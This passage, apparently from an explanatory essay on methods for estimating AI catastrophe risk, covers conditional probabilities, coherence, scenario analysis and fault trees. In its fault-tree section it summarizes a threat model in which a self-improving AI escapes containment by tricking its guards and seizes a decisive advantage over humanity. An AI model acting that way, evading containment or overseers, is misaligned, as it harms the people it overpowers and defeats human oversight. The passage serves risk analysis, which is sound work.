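Carlsmith answers that humanity might not need all three. A mediocre research community might solve an easy alignment problem, or people might manage with less than twenty years. He thinks some claims do require many things to go a particular way. The prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you deserves a very low probability, and multiplying the probabilities of its parts is the right way to get it. A good list of premises shows how many separate things have to happen, without inflating the number. If one hidden factor, such as Trump's skill as a campaigner, drives several premises, it should be a premise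 itself.

He also accepts part of the criticism. He was considering a higher figure for his fifth premise, because futures with a trillion dollars of damage and futures with total disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed. But he sees little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives, and he thinks at least three of his premises are separate. He also doubts that other routes account for more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI, since almost any such catastrophe would make his last three premises true. If other routes did account for half, his original 5 percent would become 10.

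Around ten reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for its six premises. Their estimates were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, so reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to do the same with others. This is weak evidence of the fallacy, because the sample is tiny and the 15 correlations aren't independent. The pattern would also appear if every reviewer had conditioned properly on the earlier premises but some were more pessimistic about AI than others.

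### Five ways to survive

A similar dispute followed the publication of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He described five things that could save humanity and estimated the chance of each, on the supposition that the others had failed:

| What saves humanity | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails |
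|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 30% |
| Near misses lead people to shut dangerous AI down | 60% | 40% |
| Superintelligence can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the chances of failure gives 2.6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog calls a risk that large insane, though it is low by the standards of people who study the subject.

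He knows about the multiple-stage fallacy but denies committing it, because each of his figures is conditional on the other safeguards having failed. He also thinks that AI differs from the Trump case, because a candidate who had survived three stages would probably survive the rest, whereas humanity could still solve alignment after ordinary training had failed to.

Harms replies that calling the figures conditional doesn't make them good estimates. Bentham's Bulldog had defended his low total partly by taking an "outside view" of each step, meaning a general sense of how uncertain such things are. In Harms's example of how this can go wrong, we give humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, since we know nothing special about a year such as 2093. The chance of catastrophe over the century then comes to 63 percent, just because we divided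 the century into years.

The second and third safeguards are the hardest to treat separately. If ordinary training fails, we have learned that alignment is harder than we hoped, so better methods are less likely to work too. If their chance of success drops from 70 to 40 percent, the total doubles to 5.2 percent. If the same discovery also lowers the chance of a shutdown from 60 to 30 percent, perhaps because companies have become used to systems that misbehave, the total rises to about 9 percent. One commenter on the review similarly objected that errors in the different estimates would probably be correlated.

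Harms also lists ways AI could end badly that the five stages leave out. People might misuse an aligned superintelligence, one rogue system among many safe ones might build a weapon, or humans might gradually lose their influence as AI systems outcompete them. Bentham's Bulldog had not meant his 2.6 percent to cover every bad outcome from AI. He had separately estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment through other uses of AI at about 8 percent.

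The first safeguard is irrelevant to the book's title, which assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. Dividing his estimate by 90 percent to make the same assumption raises it only to 2.9 percent, so he clearly rejects the title too. Harms adds that if a low overall risk depends on stopping, it is not an argument against the need to stop.

### Mean risk and median risk

When people are very unsure of the factors, multiplication also has the surprising effect that a high factor can't offset a low one. For example, five factors of 60 percent and one of 5 percent give a product of about 0.4 percent. Raising one of the 60s to 100 percent, the highest possible value, only increases the product to about 0.6 percent.

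In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates used this effect to argue that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. He asked 42 readers of online forums about AI and related subjects for probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's steps, without the 2070 deadline. He then picked one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to explain why we see no alien civilisations.

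The mean of the 5,000 products was a little under 10 percent, but about half of them were below 3 percent. A small number of very high products pulled up the mean, with about 5 percent of the 5,000 above 50 percent. Bates preferred the geometric mean of the odds, which reduces the influence of those few high results. It came to 1.6 percent.

Different ways of summarizing the same uncertainty can give very different figures for the risk. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that we live in a world where AI has a 1 percent chance of causing catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance that we live in one where the figure is 80 percent. The median risk is 1 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.8 percent. But the overall probability of catastrophe is 8.9 percent, and anyone who had to bet before learning which world we live in should use that figure. The median is the risk we would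 probably find if we learned which world we live in, so the news would probably be good. Bates therefore recommended more research on which kind of world we are in.

The main objection to his method is that it mixes different people's answers as if they were unrelated. For example, one forecaster might give each of six steps a 10 percent chance, for a total of one in a million, while another gives each step 99 percent, for a total of 94 percent. If we think each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the risk is 47 percent. If we instead choose between their answers at random for every step, the average product falls to 2.6 percent, and nearly all the combinations describe a view that neither forecaster holds.

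Bates agreed that this was the strongest argument against his method and repeated the calculation using each person's own answers. The mean rose to about 17 percent and the geometric mean of the odds to 2.3 percent. Mixing different people's answers had lowered both, but the gap between them remained wide. So Bates was right that a few very high estimates account for much of the average, though his simulation understated the risk.

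### Coherence and sure losses

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100 percent, and no claim can be more probable than something that follows from it.

We can use the second of these rules to check Carlsmith's figures. If his six premises are all true, so are the three premises of his shorter argument, so the three together must be at least as probable as the six. But the figures for the shorter argument, 65, 35 and 20 percent, multiply to 4.6 percent, against 5.1 percent for the longer one. Strictly speaking, his numbers are incoherent, though only by half a percentage point. He rounds both totals to 5 percent and regards such small differences as noise.

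Soares's two lists conflict more noticeably. He was certain that there would be strong incentives to build the systems if they were feasible, so adding that premise shouldn't change his probability that alignment is hard. But he put that probability at 95 percent in the short list and 90 percent in the long one. He had chosen the figures quickly, and comparing the lists showed him which estimates to reconsider.

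The usual argument for coherence is that a person with incoherent probabilities would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the argument in the 1920s and 1930s. Recall the author whose contradictory figures a Bayesian network would hide: a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by 2040, a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives and none if it doesn't, but only 10 percent overall instead of 20. This author should regard all three of the following bets as fair:

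- Pay 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if superintelligence arrives and causes a catastrophe. If it doesn't arrive, the 40 cents come back.
- Sell somebody else, for 10 cents, a ticket worth a dollar if there is a catastrophe.
- Pay 20 cents for a ticket worth 40 cents if superintelligence arrives.

| What happens | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives and causes a catastrophe | +60 cents | −90 cents | +20 cents | −10 cents |
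| It arrives without a catastrophe | −40 cents | +10 cents | +20 cents | −10 cents |
| It doesn't arrive | 0 | +10 cents | −20 cents | −10 cents |

The author loses 10 cents in every case. If the probabilities had been coherent, no set of bets at the author's own prices could have guaranteed a loss.

The bets show that the author has valued the same thing at two different prices, even though people can refuse to bet and nobody would collect the winnings after human extinction. De Finetti also found an argument that doesn't use bets, based on a score for accuracy. To calculate the score, you give each claim a value of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, subtract the forecaster's probability, square the difference and add up the results. A lower total is better, and for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower total whatever turns out to be true.

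### How much doubt a valid argument allows

If the premises of a valid argument are certain, so is the conclusion. Adams showed that if the premises are uncertain, the uncertainty of the conclusion (the probability that it is false) is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises.

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false. The probability that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false.

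Suppose a valid argument has six premises, each 90 percent likely by itself. Each has a 10 percent chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 60 percent, and the conclusion is at least 40 percent likely. The worst case is that the premises are false in different futures. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the first premise is false in ten, the second in another ten, and so on, which leaves 40 where all six are true. If all six are false in the same ten futures, they are all true in the other 90.

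Six conditional probabilities of 90 percent mean something different. If each premise is 90 percent likely given all the earlier ones, the chain rule applies, and the probability that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. A reader who finds "90 percent" beside each of six premises therefore has to check whether the figures are conditional:

| What the six figures of 90% mean | Probability that all six premises are true |
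|---|---|
| Each premise is 90% likely by itself | Anywhere from 40% to 90% |
| Each premise is 90% likely given the earlier ones | 53% |

In both cases, the conclusion can be more probable than all the premises being true together, because it could be true even if a premise is false.

If an argument has ten premises, each with a probability of 90 percent, Adams's bound guarantees only that the conclusion's probability is at least zero. A long deductive argument can therefore have convincing premises and a conclusion we should reject. The guaranteed minimum is much higher when the argument is shorter or rests on a few premises we are nearly certain of.

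### The running example with probabilities

The three premises of the running example cannot all be true, so at most two are true in any possible future. The average number of true premises across the futures a forecaster considers, weighted by the probability of each future, is therefore also at most two. This average equals the sum of the three premises' probabilities, so that sum cannot exceed 2.

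Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities:

- (1) Somebody builds superintelligence by 2035: 0.8
- (2) The alignment method isn't ready before 2041: 0.7
- (3) Nobody builds superintelligence before the method is ready: 0.6

Probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 each look moderate, but they add up to 2.1, which is inconsistent if at most two of the three premises can be true. A forecaster who paid 80, 70 and 60 cents for tickets that each pay a dollar if the corresponding premise is true would spend $2.10 and get back at most $2.

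The smallest repair, measured by the sum of the squared changes, splits the excess of 0.1 equally, so each probability falls by about 0.033, to 0.767, 0.667 and 0.567. Taking the whole 0.1 from one premise would make that sum three times as large. If the first two premises turn out true and the third false, De Finetti's score is 0.490 with the original numbers and 0.487 with the new ones. The improvement is small, but the score improves in every possible case.

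This correction uses no information about AI, so it doesn't show which estimate was wrong. A forecaster who had studied alignment carefully but only guessed the date of superintelligence might reasonably keep 0.7 for (2) and lower (1) to 0.7.

The repaired numbers also imply a surprisingly definite view. They add up to exactly 2, which is possible only if exactly two premises are true in every future the forecaster considers possible. The chance that (3) is the false one is 1 − 0.567, or about 43 percent. In those futures, somebody builds superintelligence by 2035 and no alignment method is ready until at least 2041. A forecaster who finds this too definite has to lower the probabilities further.

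A contradiction among many premises limits the probabilities a forecaster can give them much less than a contradiction among a few. If ten claims can't all be true but any nine can, a person can coherently give each a probability of 90 percent. So a contradiction in a long list of someone's opinions doesn't show that they were careless, provided they didn't claim to be certain of each one.

### Testing real forecasters

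Coherence is useful for testing forecasts about the distant future, since we don't have to wait for the outcome. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their program generates questions about future events, combines them into logically related groups, and asks a model for a probability for each. One check compares the probability that an event will happen with the probability that it won't. Another tests the chain rule, using the probabilities of one event, of a second event given the first, and of both together.

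"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" measures the inconsistency in a model's forecasts by how much a trader could be sure of earning from it. For example, if a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning a presidential election, a trader could sell two tickets at the model's prices for $1.20, and at most one of them would pay a dollar. Models with smaller inconsistencies tended to forecast more accurately on questions whose answers were known. The researchers also released a further set of questions that will resolve by 2028.

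Despite this correlation, removing a model's violations wouldn't necessarily make it accurate. A model that answered 50 percent to everything would pass the check on opposites, though its answers would carry no information. It would fail the chain-rule check, because 50 percent of 50 percent is 25 percent, not 50.

For human forecasters on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute has tried a method called conditional trees. A tree starts from an event that might happen in the next few years and gives the probability of a later outcome for each answer. Coherence links the branches to the overall forecast:

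P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe given the event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe given no event)

The first person's figures in the institute's illustration of a crux pass this check, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to find events that would change their minds about AI risk. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, given different answers to the questions. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much a forecaster should expect to learn from the answer to each question. On average, the new questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

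That ratio is uncertain because only eight people made the estimates. It also measures how much the forecasters expect an answer to change their own opinions. If they are wrong about what leads to extinction, the answer to a question may change their opinions a lot even though the question has little to do with extinction.

### Coherent and wrong

Coherence limits only how one person's probabilities fit together, so people with incompatible views can each be coherent. In the running example, one forecaster could give the three premises 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another could give them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Both sets add up to 1.9, but the first forecaster expects superintelligence to arrive before the alignment method, and the second expects the reverse.

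To find out whose probabilities are better, we have to compare them with what happens. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the claims they give a 70 percent chance turn out to be true. We can measure calibration for elections or AI benchmarks, where there are many results. It is much harder to measure for the later steps of an argument about extinction, because there are no past superintelligences to learn from and nobody could score the forecasts if one destroyed humanity.

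Carlsmith mentions two doubts about his own estimate that no coherence test could settle. He discusses these questions mostly with people who already worry about AI, which may have influenced his judgment in ways he can't correct. He also suspects that detailed visions of the future like his are usually wrong, often for reasons that nobody discussed at the time.

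## How whole scenarios are tested for consistency

Planners who share Carlsmith's distrust of detailed predictions often describe several futures without assigning them probabilities. They therefore can't use the laws of probability to check these futures, and need another way to rule out the ones that make no sense.

### Futures as combinations

A planner chooses a few variables, such as when AGI arrives and how hard alignment is, and lists possible values for each. A scenario consists of one value for each variable, usually with a story about how the world gets there.

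Katzke's review for the research organisation Convergence Analysis covers the use of such scenarios in work on AI risk. The simplest case has only one variable. The economist Anton Korinek considered three futures: AGI in about five years, AGI in about twenty, and business as usual. The AI company Anthropic considered three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. Combining the two variables gives nine scenarios, few enough to think about one at a time.

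Looking at each variable separately can mislead us. We might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, and easy alignment to hard alignment. But as Katzke points out, if alignment is easy, AGI might do more good than harm, and then we might want it sooner.

The number of combinations grows quickly as variables are added. Hua and Belfield studied European competition law using variables that combine in 486 ways, so they judged the law against most of the variables one at a time. Ten variables with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations, which would take one person more than eighteen years to check at a minute each without breaks.

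### Ruling out pairs

General morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the mid-twentieth century, avoids this problem by checking values in pairs. For example, "no government regulates AI" is incompatible with "a treaty bans large training runs". During cross-consistency assessment, people check every pair and mark the incompatible ones. A computer then discards every combination that contains a marked pair.

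Ten variables with five values each form 45 pairs of variables, and each pair has 25 pairs of values, so there are only 1,125 pairs of values to judge. Marking one pair of values as incompatible removes 390,625 combinations of all ten variables.

But the method misses the contradiction in the running example, which involves three premises. We can turn those premises into variables with two values each:

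- **Superintelligence:** somebody builds it by 2035, or nobody does.
- **Alignment method:** it is ready before 2041, or it isn't.
- **Order:** nobody builds superintelligence before the method is ready, or somebody does.

All twelve pairs of values are possible, so cross-consistency assessment accepts all eight combinations, including the impossible one in which all three premises are true.

We could check triplets of values as well as pairs, but ten variables with five values each have 15,000 triplets. We could also merge the first two variables into one with four values. "Superintelligence by 2035 and no method before 2041" would then be a single value, and a pairwise check would find that it conflicts with "nobody builds superintelligence before the method is ready". This works only if we already suspect where the conflict is. A solver that handles dates can find the conflict without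 our suspecting it first, but somebody has to define the values precisely enough for the solver to use.

Marking pairs also doesn't show whether one development would cause or prevent another. *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios* (Kosow, 2015) describes consistency as a substitute for testing scenarios against reality, since nobody can observe the future. Kosow found that planners use the word in several senses. Some methods check only whether two developments can exist together, while others check the direction of influence between them.

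### Adding up influences

Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) is a method of the second kind. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed it in 2001 and published a detailed account in 2006. Critics faulted earlier forms of cross-impact analysis, which go back to 1968, for feeding experts' guesses into complicated calculations, whereas CIB needs only addition and comparison.

Experts judge how strongly each value of one variable promotes or hinders each value of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. To test a scenario, we add up the influences of its values on every possible value of each variable. The scenario passes if, for every variable, the chosen value's total is at least as high as that of any alternative.

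In symbols, let zᵢ be the chosen value of variable i, and let C(zᵢ → v) be its influence on some value v of another variable. The scenario passes if, for every variable j and every alternative value v of that variable,

Σᵢ C(zᵢ → zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ C(zᵢ → v).

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates this with five acquaintances who influence one another's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, so there are 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom sides with Helen because her influence on him has a strength of 3 and Max's has a strength of 2. Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both scenarios even though neither influences the other directly.

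The influences can also form a cycle, unlike the arrows in a Bayesian network. In the next example, building and regulation influence each other.

### A small example about AI

Suppose that building is fast or slow, that a working alignment method is on course to arrive early or late, and that regulation is strict or light. The scores below are invented. Each score shows how the value in its row influences the value in its column.

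| Influence of | Fast building | Slow building | Early method | Late method | Strict regulation | Light regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast building | – | – | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Slow building | – | – | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Early method | +1 | −1 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Late method | −1 | +1 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| Strict regulation | −3 | +3 | +2 | −2 | – | – |
| Light regulation | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 | – | – |

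The scores in the first row are based on the assumption that fast building draws researchers away from alignment and makes governments afraid of falling behind other countries. Those in the fifth are based on the assumption that strict regulation slows building a great deal and makes companies pay for alignment research. In each row, the two scores for each variable add up to zero. Weimer-Jehle recommends this because an influence that favours one value also works against the alternatives.

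Take a scenario with fast building, a late method and light regulation. Fast building gets −1 from the late method and +2 from light regulation, for a total of +1. The other totals follow in the same way. The next table compares this scenario with one that differs only in having an early method:

| Variable | Totals with fast building, late method, light regulation | Totals with fast building, early method, light regulation |
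|---|---|---|
| Building | Fast +1, slow −1 | Fast +3, slow −3 |
| Alignment method | Early −3, late +3 | Early −3, late +3 |
| Regulation | Strict −1, light +1 | Strict −3, light +3 |
| Result | Passes | Fails, because late scores higher than early |

Of the eight possible scenarios, one other passes: slow building, an early method and strict regulation.

### Stable is not the same as possible

Users of CIB call a scenario that passes "consistent", but this is different from logical consistency. The failed scenario contains no contradiction, since researchers could stumble on a working alignment method next year even if companies were building fast and governments were doing little. It fails because the influences we wrote down make a late method more likely than an early one. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes CIB as a way to identify possible stable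 futures, and "stable" is a better word for scenarios that pass.

A stable scenario can even be logically impossible. Suppose fast building means superintelligence by 2035, a late method means the method is ready in 2041 at the earliest, and strict regulation means rules that prevent anyone from building superintelligence before the method is ready. A scenario with all three values contains the contradiction in the running example. In our matrix, this scenario is unstable because fast building gets −3 from strict regulation and −1 from the late method.

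Adding three variables that nothing else influences changes the result. Heavy investment and intense rivalry between countries each score +3 for fast building and −3 for slow, and public alarm scores +2 for strict regulation and −2 for light. The total for fast building rises from −4 to +2, and the total for strict regulation rises from −1 to +1. The early and late methods are tied at zero, so the impossible scenario passes. Even a score of −3 represents only a strong influence, which others can outweigh.

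To prevent this, the planner has to forbid impossible combinations separately. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, allow for such rules and warn that a scenario can pass CIB's test without making a fully coherent story.

Unstable scenarios can also be worth keeping. Kosow reports an objection from people who study how societies change, that inconsistencies may be where change begins. In our example, the scenario with slow building, a late method and light regulation is unstable because the influences favour both faster building and stricter regulation. If building speeds up first, we get the stable scenario with fast building, a late method and light regulation. If governments tighten regulation first, the influences then favour an early method, which leads to the other stable scenario. A planner who discards the unstable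 scenario loses the one in which the outcome depends most on who acts first.

Weimer-Jehle uses repeated adjustments like this to search for stable scenarios. The usual rule changes all failing variables at once. In this scenario, if ties leave a variable unchanged, the rule makes building fast and regulation strict in one step, reverses both changes in the next, and keeps alternating without reaching a stable scenario.

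### The IPCC's emissions scenarios

The best-known test of published scenarios examined a set of emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) released in 2000. The scenarios were based on four main storylines, short narratives about how population, the economy and technology might develop. Researchers around the world used the scenarios to model future warming.

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used cross-impact balance (CIB) analysis to score the consistency of the IPCC's four storylines and compare them with a very large number of other combinations of the same elements. The storylines' consistency scores varied widely, and the IPCC's set under-represented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

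The second finding matters more for planning because critics can question a poorly supported storyline but can easily overlook a missing one, and carbon-intensive futures are the ones climate planners most need to consider. Still, the test doesn't show that the weaker storylines were impossible or that the missing futures were likely.

### Is the method more objective?

The IPCC had used the usual method, which planners call Intuitive Logics. A group of experts discusses the main trends and then writes a few stories they find plausible. Lloyd and Schweizer (2014), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, argue that cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) is more objective than Intuitive Logics.

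Lloyd and Schweizer argue that CIB is more transparent than intuitive methods because its scores are written down. An outsider can see why a scenario passed, change a score and run the test again, whereas the reasons behind an intuitive story may never be recorded. They also argue that intuitive methods explore too few of the many possible futures. With CIB, experts judge one influence at a time, and a computer checks whole futures, including combinations nobody had thought of.

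This is a good argument for being able to trace a result to its assumptions, but a weaker one for trusting the result. In our example, someone might think that fast building would alarm governments more than it would make them fear falling behind. They would change its scores from −2 to +1 for strict regulation and from +2 to −1 for light regulation. Strict regulation would then score +2 in the scenario with fast building, a late method and light regulation, so that scenario would fail. This one change of opinion about politics would remove the race from the list and leave slow building, an early method and strict regulation as the only stable future.

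*Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) collects praise and criticism of CIB from people who have used or studied it. One of them, Eric Kemp-Benedict, warned that the worldviews of those who fill in the matrix affect the results, and that the formal procedure can hide this. A group's agreed score may also reflect a majority vote or the influence of its most powerful members. These criticisms don't contradict Lloyd and Schweizer, who claim that the method increases objectivity, not that it removes all judgment.

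A more technical problem is that CIB, like cross-consistency assessment, works with pairs. Suppose strict regulation would speed up alignment research only if building were slow. A single score for the influence of regulation on alignment can't represent that. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues say that users need considerable experience to handle such cases.

The method also takes a lot of time. Ten variables with five values each need 2,250 scores, because each pair of variables has to be judged in both directions. Most studies use 10 to 20 variables with two to four values each.

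Ross and Ross tried to save time by having a language model play a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. Fifteen variables with three values each require 1,890 scores, and the model gave a confidence rating for each. Ross and Ross then varied the scores at random to see how often a scenario remained stable. This check is useful and would also work with scores from human panels. But the five experts were all the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right. The work is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

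Discarding a dangerous scenario because it looks unstable is also a bad mistake when estimating a catastrophic risk, since people would usually prefer to err on the high side. For this reason, *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of the method without probabilities are problematic in risk assessment, and develops one that uses them.

### Fifteen million futures for AI

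Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) applied these ideas to AI in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*. According to Katzke, they used 14 variables, including how quickly AI systems become more capable, how widely they spread, which region leads and what international governance exists. The variables had 47 values in total, giving 15,116,544 possible combinations.

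Nobody could assess all of those, so Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about the individual variables. They then used general morphological analysis to find four scenarios that best represented clusters of the experts' forecasts. They named these "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence", and described each.

*AI Alternative Futures*, which seems to be the call for participants in this survey, describes the approach. Participants rated the likelihood and impact of single elements, and a model compared and combined the ratings to find combinations of elements that nobody had considered.

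Rating each element of a scenario separately doesn't show how well the elements fit together. Like the premises of an argument, values that are each likely on their own can be unlikely in combination, so the analyst needs another source of information about the combinations.

Kilian and colleagues' study drew on experts' forecasts. Katzke credits the method with reducing millions of combinations of values to four scenarios that people can think about, by treating some combinations as plausible and others as not. But he warns that the four scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts do. He had recommended scenario planning because AI experts disagree widely and their answers change with the wording of the question.

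Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, classify the study as an application of cross-impact analysis. They encourage AI companies to use this technique but recommend several others more strongly, including structured surveys of expert forecasts. They also say that techniques borrowed from other industries won't be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI.

### Five scenarios for policymakers

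The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used a simpler method for its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which it developed between August 2024 and April 2025. It chose nine yes-or-no variables, including whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether anyone knows a method that keeps very capable systems aligned, and whether at least twenty countries have agreed to restrict AI development.

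Nine such variables give 512 combinations. The centre's team checked pairs and triplets of values and discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It describes four exclusions, which together leave 210 combinations. The team then grouped similar futures into ten narratives and, after further revision, published five main scenarios with alternative endings: a plateau, a world dominated by big AI companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a takeoff.

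The centre can justify some exclusions much better than others. In one excluded triplet, a single developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and there is no international agreement. The first two conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but it could be a European company, with the leading American developer six months ahead of the leading Chinese one and both far behind the Europeans. That is unlikely, and the centre may be right to ignore it, but it is logically possible. The centre's explanation also describes the American lead as at least a year, the opposite of its own definition.

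The centre also excludes futures in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy before AI can speed up AI research. It argues that governments wouldn't treat AI as such an urgent matter of national security without that speed-up. But governments can race to build a technology that doesn't exist yet, as the United States did when it spent heavily on the atomic bomb.

The centre made a third exclusion to concentrate on futures where people misuse powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, rather than to remove an inconsistency. It left out futures where such models exist without large-scale misuse, and says it did so because misuse matters more for policy, not because the other futures are unlikely. However, the combination it lists for removal is open-weight models with *inadequate* safeguards against misuse, which seems to be the reverse of what it intended. Readers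 can notice this only because the centre published its definitions and exclusions, which supports Lloyd and Schweizer's point about transparency.

The centre decided not to assign probabilities to its scenarios. It asked 20 experts from outside the AI industry to look for gaps and implausible assumptions in them. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. After the experts' feedback, it added an ending in which the two powers act more cautiously and the rivalry continues for years. None of the nine variables covers whether there is a war, so the same combination of values could lead to either ending.

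## What a conditional risk claim supports in a decision

Scenario planners can leave out probabilities, but a government that is thinking of restricting AI research has to decide whether to do it, and so has to compare the dangers on both sides. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that the analysis of any course of action should answer three questions:

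- What can happen?
- How likely is it?
- If it does happen, what are the consequences?

Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it would do. The risk is the set of all such triplets.

Without probabilities, the pairs of scenarios and consequences describe a hazard. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, though the risk is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book also describes a hazard, because it pairs a scenario with a consequence without giving the probability that anyone will build superintelligence.

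Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability times consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people and a certainty of killing 8,000 have the same product, but only the first could end humanity. They also argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person accepts a risk only for some benefit, and only if there is no safer way to get it. So even a precise probability of catastrophe wouldn't be enough to decide whether to build superintelligence. We would also need to know the benefits and risks of the alternatives.

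### A fault tree for superintelligence

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Analysts put the failure at the top and the events that could produce it underneath, then do the same for each of those events. An AND gate joins events that must all happen to produce the event above them, and an OR gate joins events that can each produce it alone.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for one kind of disaster. In it, people build a "seed AI" that creates more and more intelligent successors, a process called takeoff. The resulting superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions have to hold:

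1. Superintelligence from takeoff is possible.
2. Somebody creates a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

The first three give the AI its advantage, and the last three make its actions unsafe. We can follow one branch from the bottom of the tree to the top:

- The seed AI finds far more computing hardware than it needs and improves too fast for anyone to intervene. Faster hardware or smarter software could have the same effect, so this is an OR gate.
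- The limits on takeoff have now failed. They would also have failed if the AI had improved slowly and nobody had stopped it, so this is another OR gate.
- The superintelligence tricks its guards into letting it out. If its developers had never confined it, it would not have needed to, which makes this a third OR gate.
- Both the limits on takeoff and the confinement of the superintelligence have failed, so containment as a whole has failed. This is an AND gate.
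- If the other five conditions also hold, the catastrophe happens.

Barrett and Baum first describe the gate in the fourth step with "or", but then say that the AI must take off *and* escape. Only the second description fits the rest of their model, because a superintelligence that stays confined has no decisive advantage.

They left two other gates undecided and labelled them "AND/OR?". One of these concerns the safety measures that developers build in before launch and those they take during takeoff. Nobody knows whether either kind would be enough alone or whether both are necessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kind has a 30 percent chance of failing, independently of the other. If either is enough, the AI's goals end up unsafe only when both fail, which has a probability of 9 percent. If both are necessary, the goals end up unsafe when at least one fails, which has a probability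 of 51 percent. A more precise estimate of the 30 percent would do little to correct the error from choosing the wrong gate.

Barrett and Baum's tree is useful even though they didn't enter any probabilities. Since all six conditions are necessary, reliably preventing any one of them would block this path to catastrophe. The tree also shows where a particular measure would help. Enhancing human abilities, for example with brain–computer interfaces, appears only under slow takeoff, because even enhanced humans couldn't keep up with a fast one. Boards that review risky research could stop some people from creating a seed AI and require others to confine theirs.

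The tree doesn't show that any of the six conditions will hold, or that this is the only path. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) insists that each step in a path needs its own argument, and that anyone who blocks one path still has to examine the others. Barrett and Baum's tree leaves out catastrophes without self-improvement. Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing it, that humanity's loss of control is not a catastrophe in itself, whereas under Carlsmith's sixth premise, permanent disempowerment is one.

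### Scenarios that are only possible

If nobody can estimate the probabilities, someone may argue that we shouldn't build superintelligence solely because it might kill everyone. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this a mere possibility argument. Such arguments are easy to construct for almost any conclusion. Building a new bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to a nuclear war through some chain of events that nobody can foresee, but so might not building it, and we have no reason to take either possibility more seriously.

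Hansson contrasts the bridge with introducing a new species of earthworm. We know much less about what would happen if we released the worms than if we didn't, so the unknown dangers don't cancel out. He gives more weight to a mere possibility if the action is new, if its effects might be unlimited in space or time, or if it interferes with a complex system that is now in balance.

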